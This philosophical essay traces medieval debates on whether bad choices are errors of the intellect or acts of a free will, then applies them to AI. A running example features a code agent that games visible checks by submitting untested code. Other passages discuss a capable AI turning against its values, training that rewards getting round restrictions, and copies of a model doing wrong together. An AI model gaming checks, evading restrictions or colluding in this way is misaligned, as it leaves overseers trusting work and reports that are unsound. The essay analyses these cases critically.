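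The argument continued after the ban. *John of Pouilly's Intellectualist Reading of the March 7, 1277 Condemnation* (Hoffmann, 2023) describes John's claim, thirty years later, that several of these articles actually endorsed intellectualism. This was a minority view, but it shows that the wording was open to conflicting interpretations.

Historians borrowed the names of the two camps, "voluntarism" and "intellectualism", from modern philosophy, as *Relations between Intellect and Will* points out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that no single theory united all the members of either camp. *Intellectualism and voluntarism*, by Tobias Hoffmann, sorts theories by whether they give primary importance to the intellect or the will, which leaves room for many positions in between. The historian Thomas Pink has also questioned the contrast. "Voluntarism" can also mean the view that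 right and wrong depend on God's will. *Varieties of Voluntarism in Medieval and Early Modern Philosophy*, which Sonja Schierbaum and Jörn Müller introduce, treats that ethical doctrine separately from the psychological one, and only the psychological one matters for whether bad choices are errors.

### Henry of Ghent and the servant with the lamp

Henry of Ghent, a Paris theologian, was one of the scholars who advised Tempier. In a disputation from about the same time, he considered an obvious argument that the intellect is superior to the will. According to this argument, the intellect directs the will, and whatever gives directions is superior to whatever takes them.

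Henry answered that there are two ways of directing someone. A master directs his servant by giving orders, but a servant also directs his master when he carries a lamp ahead of him at night so that the master doesn't stumble. The master still decides where they are going and can call the servant back. In the same way, the intellect shows the possible courses of action, while the will chooses between them and can make the intellect stop or look elsewhere.

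This answers the argument from direction well, because it shows that something can come first and still be subordinate. It also explains how the intellect can be necessary for a choice without causing it, as Henry thought, since a lamp is necessary for walking safely but doesn't make anyone walk.

The comparison is less helpful on how the will chooses. A master on a dark road knows where he is going and has some idea of why. He can think about what the lamp shows, but the will can't think. If we imagine the master as having reasons of his own, we have given him an intellect, but without one it is hard to see what he could base his decision on. Henry can reply that the will needs only an attraction to the options, since each of them is good in some respect, but he still has to explain why one attraction prevails.

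Henry also had to answer Godfrey of Fontaines, who argued that the will can't move itself because it would already need the act of willing that it lacks. Henry distinguished between having a quality and having the power to produce it. Before a person wills anything, the will isn't yet willing, but it has everything it needs to start. Scotus later supported a similar distinction by reversing Godfrey's example. Godfrey had said that cold water needs a fire to heat it, and Scotus answered that hot water taken off the fire cools by itself. The physics is wrong, since the water loses its heat to its surroundings, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. Godfrey's axiom gives no reason to think that whatever produces a quality must already have it.

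In 1285 the masters accepted the proposition that there is no malice in the will without error or ignorance in reason. This was awkward for Henry, because the bishop had condemned very nearly the same claim eight years earlier. Article 130 of the condemnation was "If reason is right, the will is right", which is logically equivalent to "if the will is not right, reason is not right".

On the usual reading, Henry accepted the proposition but took it to mean only that the error occurs at the same moment as the malice. The bad will causes the error. So if a man wills to take the tools, his reason errs as he does so, because his will has turned it away from what he had understood. Giles of Rome held a similar view.

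Henry's reading fits Tempier's stated reason for condemning article 130. Tempier objected to the idea that knowledge *makes* the will right, and Henry doesn't say that it does. Henry can accept that right reason and a bad will never occur together and still deny that improving someone's reasoning would improve their will.

### Olivi on control and blame

Henry assumed that people are free and asked which power makes them so, but by then some philosophers wanted an argument that people are free. Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, says that thinkers stopped taking free will for granted after Aristotle's works returned to western Europe. Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan who died in 1298, offered one of the fullest arguments for free will.

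Olivi begins with attitudes that nearly everyone has. We get angry with a man who injures us on purpose, but not in the same way with a falling stone. We are grateful to someone who helps us when they didn't have to. We feel ashamed of some things we have done, and we take care over decisions because we think it is up to us how they turn out. Olivi argues that these attitudes make sense only if people have control over what they will. If they don't, shame, gratitude and blame rest on a falsehood, and human beings are just animals with intellects.

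He also thinks that this control must exist at the moment of choice. Suppose a man chooses at noon to take the tools. Before noon he was able to leave them, but he hadn't chosen yet. After noon, the choice is in the past. If he can't choose differently at noon, there is no time when he both makes the choice and could make another. So if he is ever free in choosing, he must still be able to leave the tools at the moment he chooses to take them.

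Olivi says that the man who takes the tools at noon has the power, at that same moment, to leave them instead. This can sound contradictory, but it doesn't mean that the man can do both at once.

The argument is against people like Godfrey, who say we control our choices by controlling our deliberation. If a man could have deliberated differently this morning, he had control over that deliberation, but Olivi would ask whether he had the power to do otherwise at the moment he settled on a conclusion. That question starts the same regress that Kristinsson found in Aquinas's appeal to attention.

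The attitudes Olivi appeals to don't prove him right. Blame might be useful, or even unavoidable, without being accurate. A man who feels that he could have done otherwise knows only that he isn't aware of anything that settled his choice, and something may still have settled it. But if every bad choice comes from a mistake that the person couldn't help making at the time, anger at the thief makes about as much sense as anger at a faulty thermometer, so the error view has to explain such attitudes away.

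### Why Scotus thought the intellect is not free

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308) gave the most systematic version of the voluntarists' position. In his *Questions on the Metaphysics* (book IX, question 15), he starts from Aristotle's distinction between rational powers, which can produce opposite effects, and irrational ones, which can produce only one. For example, a doctor can use medical knowledge to heal or to harm, while fire can only heat.

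Scotus thinks powers differ most importantly in how they come to act. Unless something prevents it, a natural power must act, and must act in the way it does. The sun softens wax and hardens clay because wax and clay differ, not because the sun selects between the two effects. The will, by contrast, can act or not act, and can do one thing or its opposite, in exactly the same conditions.

Scotus then places the intellect among the natural powers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, someone who sees a table in front of them can't help believing it is there. They can carry the table out of the room, or choose to read a book and learn about quantum mechanics, but their beliefs then depend again on what is in front of them. We want the intellect to work this way, because if we could believe whatever we liked, we would soon get killed. But if the world determined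 the intellect's judgement, and that judgement determined the will, the person would control nothing.

Aquinas answers that no particular good is attractive enough to force a judgement, but this doesn't explain what does produce the judgement. If it is the evidence plus the person's character and upbringing, the judgement is still the product of natural causes. If it is the will, which directs attention to one feature or the other, then the will was never simply following the judgement. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hoffmann's *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* also says that intellectualists struggle to explain how natural causes don't necessitate the intellect and, through it, the will.

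An intellectualist might object that a power open to opposites needs something to complete it, just as wax, which can take any shape, needs a seal to give it one. Tempier condemned the thesis (article 135) that the will is in itself indeterminate, like matter, and that the desirable object determines it. Scotus replies that there are two kinds of indeterminacy. Wax is indeterminate because it lacks something, whereas the will is indeterminate because it has more than enough power to produce either of two acts, so it can determine itself.

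Scotus admits he can't prove this from anything more basic. His evidence is that a person who wills something experiences that they could have refrained or willed the opposite. If someone asks why the will chose as it did, he says the only answer is that the will is that kind of cause. He thinks this is no worse than saying that heat heats because it is heat. But heat always heats, so "because it is heat" explains what happens on each occasion, while "because it is a will" would fit the opposite choice equally well and so doesn't explain why the will made this one.

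The intellect still contributes to willing. At one stage, Scotus held that it is a partial cause, alongside the will. Scholars disagree about whether he later moved closer to Henry's view that the intellect is only a necessary condition. The partial-cause view also fits the wording of the condemnation, since article 194 is an error only if the desirable object is taken to be the *whole* reason why the will moves.

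The will affects what the intellect thinks about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scotus compares this to eyesight. Just as we can attend to something outside the centre of our visual field, the will can dwell on something other than what the intellect has put in front of it, and so turn the intellect towards that. Scotus also allows that willing something evil can blind the intellect for a time by turning it away from the truth. So he, like Henry, expects to find errors alongside bad choices.

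### Advantage and justice

Scotus says the will has two inclinations, which makes its freedom more than a power to choose either way for no reason, a power that would have little value. He takes this idea from Anselm of Canterbury, who developed it around the end of the eleventh century while writing about the fall of the devil.

Anselm imagines God building an angel piece by piece. God first gives it only a will for happiness. The angel has to will happiness and whatever its happiness requires, so it isn't free. An angel with only a will for justice would have to will justice, so it wouldn't be free either. Only an angel with both can will justice when it could have pursued happiness, or the reverse.

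For Scotus, the inclination to advantage draws us towards whatever perfects or benefits us. The inclination to justice draws us to love things according to how good they are in themselves, whether or not we gain by it. He describes justice as a "checkrein" on the pursuit of happiness.

A creature with an excellent intellect and only the inclination to advantage would be a true optimiser of its own good. Its intellect would work out which option benefited it most, and its will, having nothing else to respond to, would pursue that option and as much of the benefit as it could get. Scotus compares its will to an animal's appetite, because it follows the intellect just as the appetite follows the senses. The will is no freer than the appetite, even though the intellect is a better guide than the senses.

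The narrow claim would be true of this creature if a bad choice means one that is worse by the creature's own standard, because it could choose badly only if its intellect had made a mistake. In effect, Scotus agrees that there could be agents whose bad choices are all errors about value, but he thinks they would not be free and that we are not among them.

The creature would often act unjustly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it could probably still understand what justice requires. It could grasp that God is not to be hated and that lying is wrong, yet be moved by neither thought unless obeying benefited it. The code agent whose only goal is to pass the visible checks is in the same position. Aquinas would have to say that such an agent lacks some knowledge, while Scotus can say that its knowledge is complete but it lacks an inclination.

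Anselm might have resisted this use of his idea, because he thought genuine happiness never conflicts with justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who is tempted to spend her scholarship on a car instead of tuition. She thinks the car would make her happier, but in the long run the education would. If all conflicts between justice and happiness are like this, a person who abandons justice for happiness has miscalculated, as the error view claims. Scotus can avoid this conclusion because he thinks justice and happiness often do conflict in this life. For example, someone who tells a damaging truth and loses by it may have been right both that telling it was just and that they would lose by it.

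### Whether the will can turn away from happiness

Aquinas thought happiness was the one thing the will can't help wanting, as one might expect given how deep the inclination to advantage is.

In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, Duns Scotus asks whether the will must enjoy the ultimate end once the intellect has grasped it. The question is part of his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time. He first sets out an argument that the will must enjoy this end, because Avicenna defined pleasure as the union of a thing with what suits it, and the ultimate end necessarily suits the will.

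Scotus rejects the conclusion. He argues that if the will had to embrace happiness whenever the intellect presented it, the will would also do everything it could to keep happiness in view, just as a heavy stone would remove any obstacle to its fall if it could. But the will doesn't do this, since people let their minds wander from happiness to their dinner or their work.

According to Scotus, a person can will an object, will against it, or refrain from willing at all. Nobody can will against happiness or want misery for its own sake. But a person can refrain from willing happiness, even while contemplating it, and he thinks this is enough for freedom.

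William of Ockham, a Franciscan of the next generation, thought the will can reject happiness outright. One of his arguments is that some people want to die, and can want this while knowing that nobody can be happy without existing. Ockham argues that if they can knowingly reject existence, which happiness requires, they can reject happiness too. He adds that believers sometimes commit sins that they are convinced will deprive them of eternal happiness.

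An intellectualist will say that people who want to die usually want their suffering to end, which they see as a good. That is often true, but it doesn't fully answer Ockham's point that they are prepared to give up happiness to end their suffering. A better reply is that rejecting something happiness requires is different from rejecting happiness. A patient may refuse an operation he knows he needs in order to recover, and still badly want to recover. Godfrey couldn't use this reply without giving up an argument of his own, because he thought it inconsistent to want recovery and refuse the only cure.

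Ockham held that a morally good act is one that right reason dictates and that the person wills because right reason dictates it. A person can judge correctly what to do and still fail to will it for that reason.

### Whether such a choice is arbitrary

If Scotus is right, two men with the same beliefs, desires and character could both judge that they should leave the tools, and one could still take them while the other leaves them. But then nothing about the men before they chose would explain why they chose differently. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, the will simply chooses, and both the choice and the resulting action become mysterious.

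Choices that nothing explains are a difficulty for people who introduced a self-moving will to make sense of blame. It doesn't matter if nothing explains why a shopper took one of several identical cans of soup. But if nothing explains why the thief took the tools, it is unclear why we should blame him, and the theft starts to look like bad luck. Critics still raise this objection. Dominik Perler's chapter in *Varieties of Voluntarism in Medieval and Early Modern Philosophy* is titled "Does Voluntarism Lead to Irrationalism?"

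The standard reply is that reasons incline the will without necessitating it. The idea was familiar from debates about astrology, where moderates could say that the stars dispose people to act in certain ways but don't force them. Tempier's article 207 makes a similar concession by permitting talk of an inborn disposition, as long as it concerns natural events and is only a disposition.

There is nothing incoherent in the idea of inclination without necessity. Some learning programs choose by a rule called softmax, under which the better an action looks, the more likely the program is to select it. If testing is worth 8 and submitting −2, one version of the rule gives

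$$P(\text{test}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8-(-2))/5}} \approx 0.88,$$

where the 5 sets how strongly the values influence the choice. The program's values incline it heavily towards testing, and it submits about 12% of the time. An observer who knows the values can predict its behaviour fairly well over many trials.

The reply also restores much of our ability to explain the choice. We can say that the thief took the tools because they would be useful to him, since that reason attracted him and he acted on it. But we can't explain why he acted on it *rather than* on his reason for leaving them. Many good explanations have this limitation. A person's lung cancer may be due to smoking, although most people who smoked as much didn't get it.

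The limitation matters more here, though, because the thief judged that the reason he acted on was the weaker one. Davidson's account of weakness of will leaves a similar gap, but Davidson could fill it by saying that the weaker reason had the stronger effect. Scotus can't say this, because on his view the strength of the causes left the choice open. The softmax program also shows that being inclined without being necessitated isn't enough for the control Scotus wants, since the program has no control over its random draws. Scotus would say that the will differs from the program because the will determines itself, which may be true but doesn't explain how it does so.

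Gottfried Leibniz, who made the phrase "incline without necessitating" famous in the seventeenth century, thought that people always choose what they are, on balance, most inclined to choose. He denied that such choices are necessary only in the sense that choosing otherwise would involve no contradiction. No voluntarist would welcome this view, since it makes the condemned article 164 true.

A voluntarist who rejects Leibniz's version has to accept that some choices have no complete explanation.

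### Justice as a second term in a utility function

A decision theorist may think Scotus has only described an agent that cares about two things. If $A$ is the advantage that an act brings the agent and $J$ is how just the act is, the agent could maximise

$$U = A + \lambda J,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to justice. Suppose telling a damaging truth has an advantage of −5 and a justice of 8, while lying scores 0 on both. The truth is then worth $-5 + 8\lambda$, so the agent tells it if $\lambda$ is above 0.625 and lies if it is below. A liar of this kind gives justice too little weight, which is a wrong valuation, and the wide claim covers the lie.

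Scotus's image of a checkrein fits this formula badly, because a rein limits how a horse runs rather than giving it another thing to want. But this is a problem only for the formula, since an agent that pursued its own advantage within limits set by justice would still be optimising.

Freedom is much harder to model. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the two inclinations produce a single ranking, and the agent has to choose the top option. It is then in the position of Anselm's unfinished angel, though with a more admirable goal. Scotus thinks a person who has judged both the advantage and the justice of an act can still follow either inclination, a power that no fixed weight represents.

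The decision theorist could let the weight vary, so that a person has a low $\lambda$ when they lie and a high one when they tell the truth. If the only evidence for the weight is the choice itself, the proposal fits any choice, so it can't explain why the person made the one they did. If there is independent evidence, such as what the person sacrifices for justice on other occasions, the proposal can be tested. Scotus would then have to say that a person whose weight is high, and who knows that telling the truth scores higher, can still lie.

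## Whether an agent free of error and passion could choose badly

Scotus thought a person can judge correctly and still choose the worse option, while Aquinas thought that whenever someone chooses badly, something has gone wrong in their thinking. Human examples rarely settle this, because a thief who takes his neighbour's tools is usually also tempted, badly brought up or confused about something. Medieval theologians had a clearer example in the first sin of the angels.

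Most medieval theologians took the story of the fallen angels from Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. God created all the angels good, and they remained so for a short time. Then each made a first free decision. Some turned to God and became unable to sin, while Lucifer and his followers sinned and could never will well again. Hoffmann points out that the story rules out each of Aristotle's explanations of bad conduct. Before they sinned, the angels had no passions to cloud their thinking, no bad habits and no flaws in what they knew, so only thinking and willing could have produced their choice.

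Whether an angel *could* fall is a philosophical question, though whether any really did is a question about revelation. Hoffmann compares the medieval discussions to modern thought experiments.

### Anselm's devil

In Anselm's late eleventh-century dialogue *Fall of the Devil*, a student asks his teacher how the devil came to sin. One traditional answer was that the devil lacked perseverance, the gift of staying good, because God hadn't given it to him. Anselm replies that God offered it and the devil didn't accept it. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, compares the devil to a man who has no horse because he turned one down. The devil turned down perseverance because he wanted something he couldn't have along with it. Anselm doesn't say what this was, but he insists that it was a real benefit and that God later gave it to the angels who stayed good.

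So the devil was right to think the thing was good, and he knew that he ought not to take it and would deserve punishment if he did. In Anselm's account, the only relevant fact he didn't know, and couldn't have known, was that God would actually punish him. If he had been certain of that, Anselm thinks, he could not have freely chosen what would make him miserable.

Anselm blames the devil for abandoning justice, which would have been wrong even if God hadn't punished him. The devil's uncertainty about punishment helps to explain how he could take the risk, but not why taking it was wrong. Someone who thinks every bad choice is an error could say that he underestimated the chance of punishment. If the extra good was worth 10 and the punishment −1,000, sinning was a good bet only if that chance was below 1%. But the good angels were equally uncertain and didn't sin.

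When the student asks why the devil willed as he did, the teacher answers that he simply willed it, and that nothing else pushed or attracted his will. For Anselm, the fault is neither a miscalculation nor an omission. He does not explain why the devil followed his inclination to advantage while other angels with the same inclination followed justice.

Wood thinks Anselm has solved only the easier of two problems. The easier one is how the devil's choice could be free and still his own. If his desires caused it, God, who gave him those desires, is responsible. If nothing caused it, the choice looks like an accident that happened to him. Anselm answers that the devil had two inclinations, neither of which determined his will, so whichever he followed, he acted on a desire of his own. The harder problem is why the choice would have made sense to him. If a man chose a slice of cake over a fortune,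 we would want more of an explanation than that he wanted the cake.

Wood answers with a model from the economics of consumer choice. Each angel divides a limited resource, such as attention or effort, between perseverance and the forbidden good, and some division makes it happiest. God then commands the angels to take less of the forbidden good than they could, as if its price had gone up. An angel that obeys is less happy for the time being. The devil, who doesn't expect punishment, correctly works out that he will be happier if he carries on as before. Only afterwards, as he dwells on his success, do his desires become so distorted that he wants nothing except the forbidden good.

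On this model, the first sin came from a correct calculation, at least for the short term. This makes the devil's choice much easier to understand. But the good angels began with the same preferences and received the same command. Wood suggests that they may have feared punishment or hoped for a reward. If so, the good and fallen angels had different expectations, and the devil may have made an ordinary mistake about the consequences. If they had the same expectations, the model doesn't explain why one group obeyed and the other didn't. Wood has made Anselm's mystery more precise, but I doubt that anyone who found it mysterious will think he has solved it.

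### Aquinas and the craftsman's ruler

Aquinas faces a harder task than Anselm, because he thinks people choose what they judge good. In *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, question 63 of the first part of his *Summa theologiae*, he considers an objection based on that view, which concludes that an unfallen angel cannot sin. According to the objection, we desire only what is good or seems good, and only real goods seem good to an unfallen angel. The angel can therefore desire only real goods, and nobody sins by desiring those.

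Aquinas replies that there are two ways to sin. One is to choose something bad in itself, as an adulterer does, and this always involves ignorance or error. The other is to choose something good without regard to the rule that should govern it, as when a person prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down. The second doesn't require ignorance, only that the person fail to consider something they ought to consider.

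In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Malo*, Aquinas argues that the good the devil chose was ultimate happiness, which he wanted to reach by his own powers, without God's grace. Aquinas denies that the devil wanted to be God's equal in every respect. The devil knew that this was impossible, and he wouldn't have wanted it anyway, because a creature raised to a higher nature would no longer be itself, just as a horse that became a man would no longer be a horse.

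Aquinas explains how the devil came to leave out the rule by comparing him to a craftsman with a ruler. A craftsman can't hold his ruler all the time, and he does nothing wrong by putting it down. His fault begins when he starts to cut without it. In the same way, nobody can, or must, think about God's law at every moment, but a person sins by choosing without thinking about it. Aquinas adds that we needn't look for a further cause of this failure, because the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough.

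Barnwell, in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*, explains why Aquinas needed such an unusual defect. Aquinas thought a bad act must come from some defect in the agent. The defect must be in the will rather than the intellect, because ignorance excuses a wrongdoer or lessens the fault, and the agent must have caused it voluntarily. But if causing it were already a sin, that sin would need an earlier defect to explain it, and so on without end. Aquinas therefore needed a defect that is voluntary but innocent, like putting down a ruler.

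Barnwell considers two readings of the solution and thinks it fails on both. On the first, the devil is not thinking of the rule when he chooses. He was not to blame when he stopped thinking about it, and he now has no thought that would prompt him to recall it, so he seems unlucky rather than wicked.

On the second reading, the devil has the rule in mind but chooses on the basis of something else. That makes it easy to see why he is to blame. But "not using the rule" then means little more than choosing against it, so it doesn't explain his choice.

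Inattention is also a less plausible explanation for grave wrongs than for minor ones. Wood discusses a similar theory by Scott MacDonald, whose example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he isn't thinking of his promise to take his children to the park. That is easy to believe, but it is harder to believe that a museum visitor tried to steal the Mona Lisa because it slipped his mind that stealing is wrong and that the painting is heavily guarded. The devil's lapse is more like the attempted theft. Aquinas also says that angels don't reason step by step, so the devil can't have lost track of the rule halfway through a long deliberation.

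It is unclear whether an omission of this kind is a miscalculation. In an early commentary, excerpted in *On Fallen Angels* with an introduction by Robert Pasnau, Aquinas says that an option can be worth choosing under one condition but not when all the relevant conditions are considered. He concludes that angels can err in their choices. The code agent erred in a similar way when it considered only the value of a clean submission, and the narrow claim counts that as a faulty computation.

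A defender of the narrow claim could say the same about the craftsman who cuts without his ruler, since his reasoning leaves out something relevant. But according to Aquinas, it is missing because the will was free to use the rule or not, and no false belief or earlier mistake led the devil to leave it out. So even if the devil's choice contained a miscalculation, something other than calculation caused it, and correcting the miscalculation would not have removed that cause.

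Aquinas may also have attributed more ignorance to the devil than his theory requires. He says in *De malo* that nobody aims at what they take to be impossible, and that angels could lack knowledge of matters concerning grace. If the devil aimed at supernatural happiness by his own powers, which Aquinas thinks no creature can achieve, he presumably didn't realise it was impossible. His sin would then involve a mistake about means. In the *Summa*, Aquinas also suggests that the devil may have settled for a happiness within his natural powers and turned away from the greater happiness that grace offered. This wouldn't require a mistake about what was possible, but it again raises Wood's question of why anyone would prefer the cake.

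### Scotus and immoderate desire

Scotus agrees that the devil wanted happiness, and he sees nothing wrong with that. The devil's fault was that excessive self-love led him to want happiness immoderately, which could mean too intensely, too soon, or without having earned it. He failed to restrain this desire even though his inclination to justice enabled him to do so.

The devil could know exactly how he ought to want happiness, so this is not a miscalculation. It is an omission only in the sense that his will failed to restrain itself, not that his intellect failed to think of something.

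A defender of the wide claim may answer that anyone who wants happiness too much overvalues it, so the devil had a wrong valuation. Scotus could accept this as a description of the devil's sin, but not as an explanation of it. God created the devil good, so he didn't start with a wrong valuation that later led him to sin. Wanting happiness too much was itself something he did, and, as in Anselm's account, nothing explains why he did it when an angel with the same knowledge and inclinations held back.

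### How much the angels prove

Hoffmann finds this gap in all the medieval theories he studies. Even the intellectualists concede, at least by implication, that knowledge can't fully account for a free choice. Most of the medieval authors think something goes wrong in the sinner's thinking, so they rule out what Hoffmann calls "clear-eyed evildoing", where a person does evil in full awareness that it is evil and will harm them. But they don't think the faulty thinking fully explains the evil choice.

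If the angels could fall, that is a serious problem for the wide claim. Theologians believed on the authority of scripture that some angels fell, so they only had to explain how. Some of the ablest medieval philosophers failed to explain how a good agent with nothing wrong in its thinking could choose badly, so a reader who doesn't believe that angels fell can argue that perhaps such an agent couldn't. According to Hoffmann, Aristotle would have found the hypothesis absurd. The case of the angels helps show what each theory implies, but it isn't evidence that anyone has ever chosen this way.

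### Augustine's pears

Augustine of Hippo describes an actual case in book II of his *Confessions*, written around 400. One night when he was sixteen, he and some friends stole a load of pears. He wasn't hungry, and he had better pears of his own. They tasted a few and threw the rest to the pigs. Augustine says he loved the wrongdoing itself. *Augustine and Anselm on the Essence of Moral Responsibility* points out that he refuses to excuse himself with a reasonable explanation for what he did.

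If we take Augustine at his word, he wanted a thing purely because it was bad, which Aquinas thought impossible. But Augustine keeps looking for something good that he might have been after. He remarks that even the conspirator Catiline committed crimes for the sake of something else. Augustine wonders whether getting away with something forbidden gave him an illusion of freedom and power, a poor imitation of God's.

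He also says he would not have done it alone. He and his friends laughed at the thought of deceiving the owners, and a boy is ashamed to hang back when others say "let's go". So the theft gave him fun and the approval of his friends, which are ordinary goods.

The wrongness may still have attracted him. Suppose it was worth 2 to him and the company was worth 4, while the risk and effort were worth −3. Stealing the pears with his friends comes to 3, so he goes. Stealing them alone comes to −1, so he stays in bed. The remark fits this description, but it counts against a simpler story in which he stole the pears only because stealing was wrong, since that reason was there whether or not his friends were.

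### Whether an AI with the right values could steal pears

An argument from 2026 applies Augustine's story to artificial intelligence. In its scenario, developers have solved every familiar safety problem and built an extremely capable system that has the right values, accepts correction and isn't pretending. It may even love the good for its own sake. According to the argument, such a system could still do something terrible, because an agent with enough intelligence can think about its own values and may come to resent them. It might then choose against the good because it is good.

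The author grants that current language models don't have this kind of agency, and that it might require a soul, a body or something else that no computer could have. The author also admits that the thesis can't be falsified, because no evidence about an agent's values could rule out that the agent might choose against them.

The main difficulty is to say what would move the system. On this argument, it might take pleasure in violating its values. But that pleasure is itself something an agent can value, like the 2 in the example of the pears. A system that values it therefore has one wrong value, which the wide claim covers. If the system takes no such pleasure, and nothing else it cares about favours the bad act, it isn't acting *because* the act is wrong. Its choice would be more like a random draw from an ε-greedy program, which can be dangerous but has little to do with the choice Augustine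 describes.

The author expects critics to reply that a system that behaves like this was never aligned, meaning that it never really had the values its developers intended. The author rightly says that this reply can make the claim "aligned systems don't act badly" true by definition. If any bad act is enough to prove that a system was never aligned, a developer learns nothing from that claim before switching the system on.

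But the critic can define alignment without referring to the act in dispute. Suppose developers could establish a system's values beforehand, from its choices in other situations or from its internal workings. If they found a preference for breaking rules, they would have independent grounds for saying that the system wasn't aligned. If they found no such preference and the system still chose against its values, the case would count against the critic's claim. How well anyone can establish an agent's values is a separate problem.

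No amount of good behaviour can refute the claim that a bad choice is *possible*, but this is a bigger problem for the argument than for its critics, because the same is true of many possibilities that nobody worries about. To be useful to a developer, the argument would have to include a rough estimate of how likely pear theft is, or some account of what would make it more likely.

It doesn't do this, because it includes no account of how training would produce such a choice. Training might do so in at least two ways. If a program earned reward by getting round restrictions, training could strengthen a general tendency to get round them, and the program might come to value doing so. A model trained on human writing might also become attracted to forbidden things by learning from stories about people who were. But both would be training failures that left the system with a bad habit or a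 wrong value, and the argument assumed that developers had already prevented those.

Augustine stole the pears with friends and says he would not have done it alone. Many copies of a model may run at once and work together, and they might likewise do as a group what none of them would do alone. This is the most plausible part of the argument. Agents that each behave well separately might copy one another's mistakes, or each might take the others' participation as a sign that the plan is acceptable. But they would then go wrong through false beliefs or a habit of conforming, without any of them having to want to do wrong. This is a reason to test agents in groups, but not a reason to expect them to do wrong for its own sake.

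A defender of the argument could drop the claim that the system's values are entirely right and claim only that they look right when nothing is forbidden. A taste for transgression would have no effect then. If the owner had told Augustine to help himself, the pears might not have interested him at all. A developer who checked only what a system wants in ordinary cases could therefore miss the taste. To look for it, they would have to forbid something harmless and see whether the system then wanted it more. This version of the argument makes a prediction, but it also attributes the pear theft to a wrong valuation that is unusually hard to find.

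A more ambitious defender could appeal to Anselm and Scotus, who didn't think a free choice needed a mechanism and so wouldn't object to the lack of one here. But Scotus attributed this freedom only to the will, and a trained program looks much more like what he called a natural cause. Its parameters and input determine what it does, apart from random draws that it doesn't control. To use Scotus's answer, the defender would first have to show that a program could have a will in his sense.

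## Whether behaviour alone can show which explanation is right

Behaviour is evidence about an agent's values only if the observer already has some idea of how the agent gets from values to actions, and people who disagree about bad choices disagree about how that happens. A developer who looks at the code agent's past behaviour to learn what it values, or why it submitted its program untested, therefore has to start with some view on the point in dispute.

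### Many rewards fit the same policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would make sense of it, the reverse of learning a policy from a reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and there are always many. Any policy is optimal if the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise. Any policy is also optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because then no other policy would do better.

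Suppose an observer sees the code agent submit when the risk of a fault is 0.2, and assumes that it knows the risk and maximises expected utility. Let a clean submission be worth 10 and testing 8. If a faulty submission is worth $f$, the agent submits only if

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2f \ge 8,$$

so the observer learns only that $f$ is at least 0.

Watching the agent at other levels of risk helps. If it submits whenever the risk is below 0.4 and tests whenever it is above, the two options must be equally good at 0.4. Then $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4f = 8$, so $f = 5$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities in a similar way, and the method works as long as the agent maximises expected value.

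Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. People forget things, plan badly and have false beliefs, often in systematic ways. If an agent may have failings like these, even an observer who knew what it would do in every situation couldn't work out what it wants.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Of the five routes to submitting, only the wrong valuation belongs to the reward, while the false belief, the faulty computation, the action against better judgement and the dropped resolution belong to the planner.

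An observer sees only the policy that an agent's reward and planner produce together. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway.

Here are five accounts of an agent that submits when the risk is 0.2:

| How the agent chooses | Value of a faulty submission, a clean one, and testing | Submitting and testing come out at | Choice |
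|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher total | 5, 10, 8 | 9 and 8 | submits |
| Takes the lower total | −50, 10, 8 | −2 and 8 | submits |
| Takes the higher total | 50, −10, −8 | 2 and −8 | submits |
| Judges the higher total better, then submits anyway | −50, 10, 8 | −2 and 8 | submits |
| Ignores its values | 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | submits |

The first agent perfectly maximises odd values. The second has the right values but perfectly minimises them. The third maximises the right values with their signs reversed, so it will always act the same way as the second. The fourth correctly judges what to do but does something else.

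Nobody would seriously propose the second account, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to reject it in favour of the third.

Watching the agent at a different risk would eliminate some of these accounts. If the risk fell to 0.01, the second and third agents would test, while the others would still submit. But a new set of accounts would then fit the longer record.

For example, an agent that submits up to a risk of 0.4 might know the risk $p$ but value a faulty submission at 5. Its expected value for submitting is then $10 - 5p$. Or it might correctly value a faulty submission at −50 but believe that every risk is a twelfth of its true size. Its expected value for submitting is then $10 - 60(p/12)$, which is also $10 - 5p$. These two agents would make the same choice between submitting and testing at every risk, so their choices could not distinguish them. Yet the narrow claim covers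 only the second agent, whose mistake is a false belief.

The observer could offer the agent bets on whether the code has a fault, since an agent that underestimates the risk should accept bad odds. This is a sensible test, but it assumes that the agent uses the same estimate when it bets as when it submits code. If Haas is right that people have several valuation systems, that assumption could be false.

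### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it.

If a planner and a reward fit an agent's behaviour, a program can produce the agent's policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to print an account on which the agent ignores its values, or one on which it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does. These empty accounts are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so every account of an agent,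 however sensible, has an about equally simple counterpart on which the agent wants the exact opposite but plans so badly that it behaves the same way.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes a single character to write. The proof assumes a language in which the steps just described are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

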